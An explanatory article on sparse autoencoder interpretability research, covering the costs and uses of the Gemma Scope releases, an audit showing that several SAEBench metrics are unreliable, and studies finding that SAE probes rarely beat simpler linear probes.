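Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, x = (3.1, 3.9), and the SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same weights as the decoder, and the constants are zero. The encoder first scores how well x matches each direction, which gives 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. If all three latents stay active, x̂ is (6.09, 7.88), about twice x, because the third latent represents the same thing as the other two together.

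Gemma Scope sets σ to JumpReLU, a function that gives each latent a threshold. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and any other score becomes zero. With a threshold of 4 for every latent, only the third latent's score stays nonzero, and x̂ is 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98). The reconstruction error is 0.02, so the loss is 0.12 if p is 0.1. The first two latents could rebuild x perfectly, but the loss would then be 0.2, so the SAE does better with one latent and a small error.

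The older ReLU function sets only negative scores to zero. An SAE could turn off the first two latents by subtracting 4 from every score, but that would also cut the third from 4.98 to 0.98 and make x̂ far too small. JumpReLU avoids this by separating whether a latent is active from how strong it is. But it is awkward to train because the number of active latents changes in jumps. Lieberum and colleagues had to adjust the thresholds with an approximation that has its own setting to tune.

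Real SAEs are much larger. Gemma 2 9B, a model with about nine billion parameters, has 3,584 activations per token at each layer, and its SAEs have between 16,384 and about a million latents.

### How a transcoder differs

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and an MLP, which processes each token separately. An SAE reconstructs its own input, but a transcoder is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, x. Its reconstruction error is ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the prediction.

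If the MLP in the example turned (3.1, 3.9) into (0, 5), a transcoder could keep the third latent at 4.98 and give it the output direction (0, 1). Its prediction would be (0, 4.98). Researchers can use an SAE to describe what information is present at a point in the model, and a transcoder to describe what a layer does with that information.

This makes transcoders useful for finding circuits. If a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on a later one is a multiplication. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also trained skip transcoders, which add a term W_skip x to the prediction. This term handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, so that the latents can represent the rest.

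### The cost of the first release

Gemma Scope covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at three places in each layer, and a few layers of the 27B model. It had more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many latents probably overlap. Google DeepMind released more than 2,000 SAEs, counting versions with different numbers of active latents.

Lieberum and colleagues put the computing used for Gemma Scope at over 20% of what it took to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts it at about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the work of a larger model that helped train the 9B model. These amounts are roughly the same, counting six operations per parameter for each token of training text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, uses this rule, and the same rule works for Gemma 2 9B with the figures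 in *Gemma 2* (2024).

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations to train | Gemma Scope's share | Operations for Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 174.6 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 20% | 6.3 × 10²² |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.24 billion | 8 trillion | 4.44 × 10²³ | 15% | 6.7 × 10²² |

A single GPU sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about five years to train the whole suite, but few projects need all of it. By the same rule, one SAE with 131,072 latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B would take about 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations, or three days on that GPU. The suite took as much computing as nearly 600 such SAEs, but only as much as about 32 projects that each needed an SAE of that size at all 42 layers. In computing alone, then, a comprehensive suite produces a net saving after far fewer projects if people use it to study several layers at once. Lieberum and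 colleagues had this sort of work in mind, and they note that earlier studies of modern models had mostly kept to a single layer.

These estimates leave out failed attempts, engineers' time and storage. The activations for one place in Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. But Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Several training jobs could also read the same data at once. A laboratory that trains hundreds of SAEs therefore pays less per SAE than hundreds of separate groups would.

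### Gemma Scope 2 and components that span layers

The second release has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as for the first release, and training over a trillion parameters.

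It also has components that span several layers, because a model may build a single concept gradually. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so it needs a separate output direction for each of those layers.

Ordinary transcoders for a model with 26 layers need 26 decoders. A cross-layer transcoder needs 351, because the latents that read from the first layer need 26, those that read from the second need 25, and so on. For Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, the number rises from 62 to 1,953. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, as does the amount of computation in a straightforward implementation. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest models. For every model they trained crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but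 here cover four layers together.

They reduced the training needed by starting from single-layer components they had already trained. Simply joining these produced many near-copies, because neighbouring layers often represent the same concept. So they went through the layers in order, and each time they chose a latent, they ruled out its closest match in each later layer.

### What users still have to pay for

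Anyone can download the components, but running them takes more memory than the model alone needs. The table gives the memory required for Gemma 2 9B at two bytes per number. Lieberum and colleagues found that this precision made almost no difference to the results.

| What the user loads | Memory |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 18.5 GB |
| One SAE with 16,384 latents | 0.2 GB |
| One SAE with 131,072 latents | 1.9 GB |
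| SAEs with 16,384 latents at all 42 layers | 9.9 GB |
| SAEs with 131,072 latents at all 42 layers | 79 GB |

An SAE for a single layer needs little extra memory, but the largest set in the table takes more than four times as much memory as the model. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with 262,000 latents for most people who want to find a concept, but suggests transcoders with only 16,000 latents for studying circuits in larger models. Google's release means researchers don't have to pay to train these components, but people with good hardware still have an advantage in the most ambitious uses.

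Users also have to find the right latents and work out what they mean. This can take longer than loading the SAE, but shared labels help.

### What the releases made possible

Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination, on identifying secret information a model has learned, and on training safer models. A study of Gemma Scope 2 gives a better idea of how much work such a release can save.

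*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests whether, for example, a latent automatically labelled "political leaders" is active whenever a text is about political leaders. Serbian is useful for testing such labels because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert between them without changing a word.

Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma 3 27B in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Karne tested latents whose labels described subject matter and that were active for both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it. If the labels were reliable, these latents should also have been active for the Serbian versions.

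| Version of the sentence | Latent inactive, layer 16 | Latent inactive, layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents failed to activate on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English. Karne had selected them for being active in English and Russian, which makes this gap look larger than it would for latents chosen without regard to language. That selection does not inflate the gap between the two alphabets, which is also harder to explain away because the words are identical. Karne did not test whether a different latent for the same subject became active instead. Still, someone monitoring a latent labelled "deception" could miss deception in Serbian, and the label would not indicate that risk.

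Karne is the study's only author. SAEs for all 62 layers and labels for four of the layers were already available. Karne paid six native speakers $125 to $200 each to check sentences, at most $1,200 in total. Without the release, a lone researcher probably could not have done this study on a model of that size.

Outside researchers have also checked the components. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several published suites, including Qwen-Scope, which covers Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen-Scope's developers had left extremely large activations out of the training data but had not published the exact cut-off. When the test included every activation, an SAE for layer 7 of Qwen3-8B did slightly worse than guessing the average activation each time. A user who didn't know about the filtering might conclude that the SAE was useless, or get poor results without knowing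 why. Publishing the cut-off would have taken the developers almost no work.

### Neuronpedia and teaching material

Karne's labels came from Neuronpedia, an open-source website for exploring the insides of models. It has a page for each latent with its label and the texts that activate it most strongly. Visitors can search for a concept and, for some models, strengthen a latent and see how the model's answers change. Johnny Lin, Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges of Neuronpedia built browser demonstrations for both Gemma Scope releases, so a student can look at latents before writing any code.

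*Announcing Neuronpedia* reports that the site began by asking the public to label neurons and then switched to hosting SAEs, with a year of charitable funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. The site now belongs to Decode, which raises money through donations and also runs the SAE library SAELens.

Neuronpedia can copy a page at very little cost, but running a model for visitors takes computing power. Visitors to its *Qwen Scope* can browse the latents from Alibaba's suite, but to search by running their own text through the model, they have to ask the Neuronpedia team to enable it.

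Both Gemma Scope releases came with a tutorial. Lewis Smith wrote the original, and Callum McDougall, who led the second release, adapted it. McDougall's interpretability course for ARENA was due to switch from the 2024 SAEs to the new ones. Such courses save newcomers time, but they teach many people to use the same methods on the same models, which could add to crowding.

### Suites from other companies

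Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* in May 2026. It contains SAEs for every layer of seven models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers two of Meta's models.

In June 2026, another team at Alibaba described a further set of SAEs, for three Qwen3 chat models, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team presents the work as concurrent with Qwen-Scope and promises to release the weights within months. Qwen-Scope covers the base versions of two of the three models, 1.7B and 8B. On Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that base-model SAEs worked almost as well on the chat model, judged by how little they disrupted its predictions. If that holds for Qwen3, the two projects partly duplicated each other. However, He and colleagues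 also trained SAEs for the 4B model and covered three places in each layer of the two smaller models, whereas Qwen-Scope covers only one.

A suite helps only people who study the models it covers. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (January 2026) used SAEs that its researchers had trained themselves for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen-Scope, released four months later, covers neither model, so it would have saved them this work only if they had switched models.

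These companies had their own reasons to pay for tools that everyone can use. Google DeepMind hoped to make Gemma 2 the best family of models for open interpretability research. Goodfire also uses its SAEs in its product, Ember, and the Qwen team uses its SAEs to improve its models. For example, when one model mixed Chinese into an English answer, the team fixed the problem by suppressing a strongly active latent for Chinese text. Because the companies benefit directly, the free-rider problem is less severe than it would be for a university group. But they choose which models to cover, and they can stop. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that Google DeepMind has already given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

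### Whether users add enough back

In the model of shared tools, output per person rose by about 55% at every field size when an outsider paid for a tool. Google paid for Gemma Scope in much the same way, though the 55% was only an illustration. The model understates the benefit in some ways, because it assumes that researchers would otherwise have made their own tools. Researchers doing a study like Karne's would more likely have chosen a smaller language model or a different question.

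But output per person still falls as more people join, unless the improvements that come with each doubling of the field make everyone about 19% more productive.

Labels are the most obvious thing for users to contribute, since a good label helps everyone who later looks at the same latent. When Neuronpedia was a labelling game, it collected over 10,000 explanations from users, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. But the first Gemma Scope alone has 30 million latents. At a minute each, labelling them all would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Neuronpedia ended the game in early 2024, and language models now write most labels. The supply of labels therefore depends mainly on computing power, and doubling the number of users does little to increase it.

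Users can do more by finding out where automatic labels fail. Karne suggests writing labels from examples in several languages, or flagging latents that respond inconsistently to the same content. Nobody has yet shown that either fix works, but if one did and the people who run the labelling software adopted it, one person's study would improve millions of labels.

Outsiders have contributed tools and methods too. Anthropic published circuit-tracer, a library that maps which latents influenced a model's answer. Michael Hanna, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and David Chanin then worked on a new version, and Neuronpedia says this version lets its visitors trace circuits in Gemma 3. Gemma Scope 2 uses cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic developed, and a training technique that Google DeepMind says fixes certain flaws in the first release. These contributions improve the tools for everyone, which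 is necessary for increasing returns.

But these useful contributions come from a fairly small group. Chanin develops SAELens, worked on circuit-tracer and trained an SAE that others have used. Lin and Bloom helped with both Gemma Scope releases. Most people who download an SAE probably publish a paper about a model without improving the SAE. The number of useful contributions may therefore depend more on funding for a few people than on the number of users.

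New models also make some contributions obsolete. A label for a latent in Gemma 2 does not apply to the latents in Gemma 3, so users had to start again in December 2025. Contributors also divide their work among a growing number of suites. Gemma Scope 2 covers ten models and Qwen-Scope another seven, and a label corrected for one model does not help with the others. Code and methods stay useful longer because people can apply them to the next model.

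Nobody has measured how much these contributions raise productivity, but a 19% improvement with every doubling of users seems unlikely. The follow-on tools probably slow the fall in output per person without reversing it. On this evidence, a funder who wants more from Gemma Scope would do better to pay a few people to maintain and test the shared tools than to attract more users and hope they contribute.

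## SAEBench: when a shared benchmark is unreliable

Several companies have released SAEs and many groups are proposing new designs, so researchers need a way to tell which SAEs are better. If ten groups have scored their designs on the same benchmark, an eleventh can look up the best-scoring design and work on improving it, without having to train and test all ten.

A common benchmark can therefore make each group's work more useful to the others, but only if the best design gets the best score. Most new designs differ only slightly from earlier ones, so the benchmark also has to detect small differences. SAE researchers mostly use a benchmark called SAEBench. In May 2026 one of its developers, David Chanin, published evidence that two of its metrics are too unreliable to use and that most of the others are poor at distinguishing similar SAEs.

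### What SAEBench measures

Researchers used to judge a new SAE mainly by how accurately it rebuilt activations with a given number of active latents. This accuracy is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show whether the latents stand for recognisable concepts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight metrics in one program and uses it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

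| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How accurately the SAE rebuilds activations, and how well the language model predicts text when it uses the rebuilt version |
| Automatic interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether a linear probe that sees only one to five latents can recognise a concept, such as French text |
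| Feature absorption | Whether a latent has unexplained gaps, such as a latent for words starting with S that misses some of them |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about Paris, such as its country, without altering another, such as its language |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject without harming other abilities |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents corrects a biased probe |
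| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing a few latents damages the probe for one concept but not the probes for others |

SCR and TPP were new. To see how SCR works, suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The probe can succeed by recognising gender, so it makes mistakes on female professors and male nurses. The program finds the latents most associated with gender, sets them to zero and tests the probe again on a balanced set. Say the biased probe was right 70% of the time and a probe trained on balanced data is right 95% of the time. If removing the gender latents raises the biased probe to 80%, the SAE has closed 10 points of a 25-point gap and scores 0.4.

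TPP uses a separate probe for each of several professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one probe, then compares that probe's loss of accuracy with the average loss of the others. If the nurse probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose four on average, the score is 0.16. Both metrics can be computed with anywhere from two to 500 latents removed.

Other researchers soon relied on these metrics. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Aligned Training* (2026) both used SCR to test whether a new method made SAEs more useful, and *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) included SCR and TPP among its five metrics. In October 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* called SAEBench "now the standard benchmark for SAE evaluation".

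SCR and TPP also contributed to SAEBench's most striking result. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few thousand latents are trained to work as a smaller SAE on their own, reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than some other SAEs but did best on five of the eight metrics, including SCR and TPP.

### Repeated runs on one SAE

SAEBench's program makes some choices at random, such as which latents to describe. Karvonen and colleagues required every metric to be deterministic, so that the same SAE would always get the same score. A program can do this by repeating the same random choices on every run, but the score still depends on those choices.

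Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests five times on a single Gemma Scope SAE, with different random choices each time, to measure how much those choices matter. The SAE stayed the same, so any difference between runs was noise. The table gives the noise as a standard deviation and as a percentage of the average score. It includes sae-probes, a version of sparse probing added to SAEBench after its publication.

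| Metric and setting | Average score | Standard deviation | Noise as a share of the score | Smallest difference one run can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

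The last column applies to a researcher who tests two SAEs once each. Both scores contain noise, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is √2 times that of one score. For 95% confidence, statisticians normally multiply this by 1.96, but Chanin uses 2.78 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. The threshold is therefore about 3.93 times the standard deviation of one score. For sae-probes that is 0.008, so a gap of 0.005 does not show that either SAE is better.

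For TPP, the threshold is nearly as large as the score. If one SAE scores 0.094, another has to score about 0.177 before a single run of each is convincing evidence that the second is better. With 10 latents removed, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, the average score is 0.025 and the noise is 39% of that. The threshold is then about 0.039, so even an SAE that scored zero would not be clearly worse than average.

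Repeating the test helps but takes time. By Chanin's formula, running TPP five times on each of two SAEs would lower the threshold for 50 latents from 0.083 to about 0.031. (Chanin's appendix gives a multiplier that implies about 0.021, but that multiplier does not follow from the formula.) One run takes 20 to 40 minutes on a high-end GPU, so all ten would take between three and seven hours. The noise also depends on the SAE. For the same TPP setting, it was only 7% on an SAE for GPT-2 small and 6% on one for Llama 3.1 8B.

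### SAEs with known features

A metric can be repeatable but useless, as ranking SAEs by file size would be. To test whether the metrics measure quality, Chanin needed SAEs whose quality was already known, which is impossible with a real language model because nobody knows its true features.

Chanin therefore used artificial activations, made by combining 16,384 known feature directions. Some of these features are active much more often than others, and some can be active only when a more general feature is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data and calculated how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. A good metric should rank the SAEs in much the same order as their match to the true directions. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship, and −1 the reverse order.

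Sparse probing did fairly well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features that the SAEs were large enough to learn. TPP with 10 latents removed had a correlation of −0.03. Oddly, its correlation was higher (0.42) on features that the SAEs were probably too small to learn.

SCR scores correlated fairly well with SAE quality when 10 latents were removed (0.65), but the correlation was −0.64 with 500 removed, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 removed, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features.

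Real activations may be structured differently from the artificial ones, so the exact correlations may not hold for them. Chanin also tried three variations of the artificial data, and SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variation had only five trained SAEs, so those figures are rough. RAVEL and automatic interpretability need real language, so Chanin could not check them this way.

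SCR and TPP did better in another of Chanin's experiments, which shuffled the decoder directions of a real SAE so that it used the wrong direction for each latent when reconstructing activations. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, and sparse probing and automatic interpretability hardly changed, because these metrics depend only on when latents are active. SCR, TPP and RAVEL all fell sharply. SCR and TPP can therefore detect severe damage that sae-probes, the most precise metric, misses. Researchers who stop using SCR and TPP should keep RAVEL or a measure of reconstruction alongside sae-probes.

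### SAEs followed through training

Training should generally make an SAE better, so scores on a good metric should rise as it continues. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two had a simpler design called BatchTopK. Scores for reconstruction, sae-probes and automatic interpretability improved in all four.

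TPP fell during training in all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were removed, but usually rose when fewer were removed. SCR with 10 latents removed fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The faster decline totals about 0.09 over the run, around three times the smallest difference a single run can detect. Someone relying on SCR could have concluded that that SAE was best near the start of training.

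The scores might also decline because longer training spreads some concepts over more latents, so that removing a fixed number of them has less effect. Karvonen and colleagues suggested something similar to explain why SCR scores fall in larger SAEs of most designs. The declines alone would therefore be weak evidence against the metrics, but the artificial data gives an independent reason to distrust them.

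The four SAEs in this experiment were deliberately very different, but researchers usually compare close variants. For a harder test, Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in only one setting, each from three random starts. Chanin then calculated how much of the variation in each of 34 scores came from that setting, and how much came from the random start or from when the SAE was tested.

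The setting accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 scores. Noise alone would exceed 20% less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven were basic measures of reconstruction and of how many latents were in use. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and a RAVEL score. Even for sae-probes with one latent, the setting accounted for only 27% of the variation. In nine scores, including the standard versions of SCR and TPP, each random start produced a different winner.

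Some of these failures may be excusable, because the four similar SAEs may be about equally good, and then no metric should separate them. But researchers often publish comparisons of such similar SAEs after training each variant only once. The rankings of the similar SAEs also varied widely from metric to metric. Among the more informative metrics, the average correlation between two metrics' rankings was 0.44 for the four different SAEs but only 0.08 for the four similar ones. A researcher who tries enough metrics can therefore probably find one that favours the new variant.

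SAEBench's result about Matryoshka SAEs is weaker without SCR and TPP, but it still has support. Matryoshka SAEs also led on sparse probing, RAVEL and feature absorption, and they differ from the other designs by much more than Chanin's close variants differ from each other.

### Whether interpretable SAEs are better for steering

A precise metric may also fail to predict what researchers want to know. Many hope to use SAEs for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to a model's activations to push its answers towards a concept. For example, strengthening a latent for cake should make the model more likely to mention cake when asked about its favourite food.

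In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026, first posted October 2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability with SAEBench's automatic test. To score steering, they steered with 100 latents from each SAE, and a language model judged whether the answers expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

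The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). So in a randomly chosen pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was stronger (0.54) among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, and absent or slightly negative among those with more than 500. Most researchers use SAEs with 20 to 200 active latents, so the overall figure may understate the correlation for typical SAEs. But each sparsity level had only 15 SAEs, so the estimates for individual levels are imprecise.

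Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that were most effective for steering, and the correlation fell to 0.08, which could be chance. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the most effective latents. That conclusion is too strong, because the interpretability score still covered the whole SAE, while the steering score now covered only a few selected latents. The result shows that an SAE's average interpretability barely predicts how well its best latents steer, but those latents could still be the easiest to interpret.

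A group that wants to steer models should therefore test steering directly. If everyone chooses SAEs by the automatic interpretability score because it is widely used, researchers may get steadily better at describing features without getting much better at controlling models.

### Errors that more groups cannot average out

Suppose many groups test whether one SAE design is better than another, and each group's test has an error with a standard deviation of five points. If the groups use separate tests with unrelated errors, some errors will favour the first design and others the second, so they partly cancel. The average result of n groups has an error with a standard deviation of 5/√n points.

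Now suppose they all use one benchmark. Part of each group's error comes from how the benchmark works and is the same for everyone, with a standard deviation of three points. The rest comes from the group's own runs, with a standard deviation of four points. A single group's error still has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, but the error in the average of n groups has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²/n) points.

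| Groups | Error with separate tests | Error with one shared benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The error with a shared benchmark never falls below three points. Three groups with separate tests would have an error of 2.9 points, so they would be more accurate than a hundred groups using the shared one. The hundred groups would also agree closely with each other, which could make them overconfident.

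Ordinary noise is less dangerous, although it causes more false discoveries when many groups are working. If 40 groups each test one worthless change at 95% confidence, on average one will appear to have found an improvement. Repeating the test will usually reveal the mistake. Much of the trouble with TPP is noise of this kind. The fall in SCR during training is different, because a hundred groups that measured it would only become more certain that training makes their SAEs worse. This problem exists from the first day, unlike in tests that become less useful as people use them.

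The calculation favors separate tests. In practice their errors would be related, because groups often borrow the same datasets and study the same few models. Separate results are also hard to combine, and a hundred groups would have to design a hundred tests. A shared benchmark can be more accurate than anything one group would build. If its built-in error were one point and each group's own error were two points, it would beat the separate tests in any agenda with fewer than 21 groups. The built-in error matters more in a larger agenda, so the benchmark needs more careful checking as more groups use it.

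### One audit for every user

That checking is much easier when everybody uses the same benchmark. Chanin's reported experiments took roughly 700 to 850 hours on one high-end GPU, and Chanin estimates that the whole project took two to three times that. At an assumed $3 an hour, the computing would have cost at most about $8,000. Everyone who uses SAEBench can benefit from this one audit, whereas a hundred private tests would each have needed their own. Chanin also published the code and the partly trained SAEs, so anyone who invents a new metric can run some of the same tests on it.

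The audit also identifies a better metric, sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets, while ordinary sparse probing uses five and SCR and TPP use two each. Errors from particular datasets can cancel across the 113, as errors can across separate groups. For each probe, sae-probes also sets an important parameter to the value that works best on held-out data, so the result depends less on a value picked in advance.

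With one latent, the noise fell from 0.009 for ordinary sparse probing to 0.001 for sae-probes, but with five latents it fell only from 0.003 to 0.002. Chanin did not test the two changes separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. The metric comes from a study of whether SAEs beat simpler methods. It is one of the quickest to run, taking 5 to 15 minutes once the activations are saved.

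The audit helps only researchers who act on it. In August 2026, three months after the audit appeared, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili argued in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that four groups of SAEBench metrics, including SCR and TPP, were "jointly sufficient" to detect the ways an SAE can fail when someone deletes some of a model's parameters. Their main finding, that the crudest deletion method does the most damage, probably holds, because the reconstruction metrics broadly agree. But they also report average TPP scores of 0.0330 and 0.0325 for the two better methods, a difference far too small to mean anything.

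In November, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used SCR and TPP again, this time as supplementary evidence about models trained on their own output. It found no clear pattern in TPP for Gemma 2 2B, which may be due more to TPP than to the SAEs. Neither paper cites the audit. Two papers from overlapping teams don't show what the whole field is doing, and other researchers are looking for alternatives. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), for example, proposes a different way to judge SAEs.

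Still, researchers have reasons to keep using a flawed metric. Their earlier results use it, reviewers recognise it, and the program calculates it automatically. SAEBench's maintainers could reach people who haven't read the audit by removing SCR and TPP from the default tests or printing a warning next to the scores.

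## Sparse autoencoder research after the negative results

SAEBench compares SAEs with one another, so it doesn't show whether they do anything better than simpler methods. Several groups tested this in 2025, and the results were mostly disappointing. By then researchers had free suites of SAEs, libraries for using them, a website full of labels and a course that taught the method. These tools seem to have kept some people working on SAEs after the disappointing results, but also to have helped researchers find the weaknesses sooner.

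### SAE probes on 113 tasks

Researchers normally train linear probes on a model's raw activations, but they can also train them on an SAE's latents. An ordinary probe has to assign weights to thousands of activations. If a single latent represents living rooms, a probe that uses it and a few others should need fewer training examples and be less affected by accidental patterns in the data.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

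Their comparison simulates a researcher who already has other methods. For each task, the researcher trains five ordinary kinds of classifier, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and scores it on separate test data. The researcher then repeats the process with SAE probes among the candidates. If SAE probes improve on the existing methods, the average test score should rise.

With plenty of examples, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in four ways they thought might favour SAEs.

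| Difficulty | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAEs |
| Unbalanced classes | Positive examples made up 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain from adding SAEs |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probes did no better than a linear probe |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Eight tasks with, for example, a different language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures | SAE probes often did worse than a linear probe |

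Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why SAE probes did poorly on unfamiliar inputs. In a task that tested whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", the probe used eight latents, including one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the latents by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant one raised the score by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another, though a third task seemed to need all eight. Labels on latents can therefore help someone repair a probe, but this evidence comes from only three tasks, which the researchers chose because the SAE probes had done poorly on them.

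The study used Gemma Scope and, for a replication on Llama 3.1 8B, a similar public suite called Llama Scope. The main tests, on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, used three sizes of dictionary, the largest with about a million latents. At the rates estimated earlier for Gemma Scope, training those three would take a single GPU about a month, and the preliminary tests used more dictionaries.

The public suites also made the result harder to dismiss. If Kantamneni and colleagues had trained their own SAEs, defenders could reasonably have blamed the training. That objection is much weaker because the SAEs came from Google DeepMind, and two of the study's five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, were on the team that made them.

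### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

The same team at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a task closer to a practical safety problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, and the team lowered the priority of basic SAE research.

Nanda explained the decision in a public exchange with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs to remove bias from classifiers. He said the negative result was only part of the reason. Other attempts to use SAEs, such as to remove knowledge from a model, had also failed. Researchers kept finding flaws such as missing concepts, and the few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovery. He would have accepted SAEs that performed nearly as well as probes, but the large gap suggested to him that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts, or that harmful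 intent wasn't a single concept for the model.

Marks replied that the failure was better evidence about how much interpretability helps with classification than about how well SAEs find concepts. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into concepts might not produce a better classifier, because a classifier that relies on a few concepts might not handle new data better than one that uses the full activations. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the labels and choose which latents to keep. Kantamneni and colleagues did something close to this with the living-room probe, and it helped there.

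A reader added in the discussion that the model's own concept of harm might overlap almost completely with the benchmark's but differ in some cases. A linear probe learns from the benchmark's labels, so it can match the benchmark's concept, while an SAE might have found the model's. Predicting whether the model will refuse a request requires the model's concept, so the reader suggested testing SAEs on that task.

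These objections weaken the result as evidence against using SAEs to describe a model. They still give a developer who wants to catch harmful prompts little reason to use an SAE, because the probe works better and needs fewer resources.

### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether good scores depend on what an SAE has learned. It compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, each latent's direction stays random, and the SAE learns only when to use it. In the second, the encoder weights stay random, so the SAE has little control over which texts activate each latent. In the third, the directions start at random and can move only a limited distance during training.

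| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without altering others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

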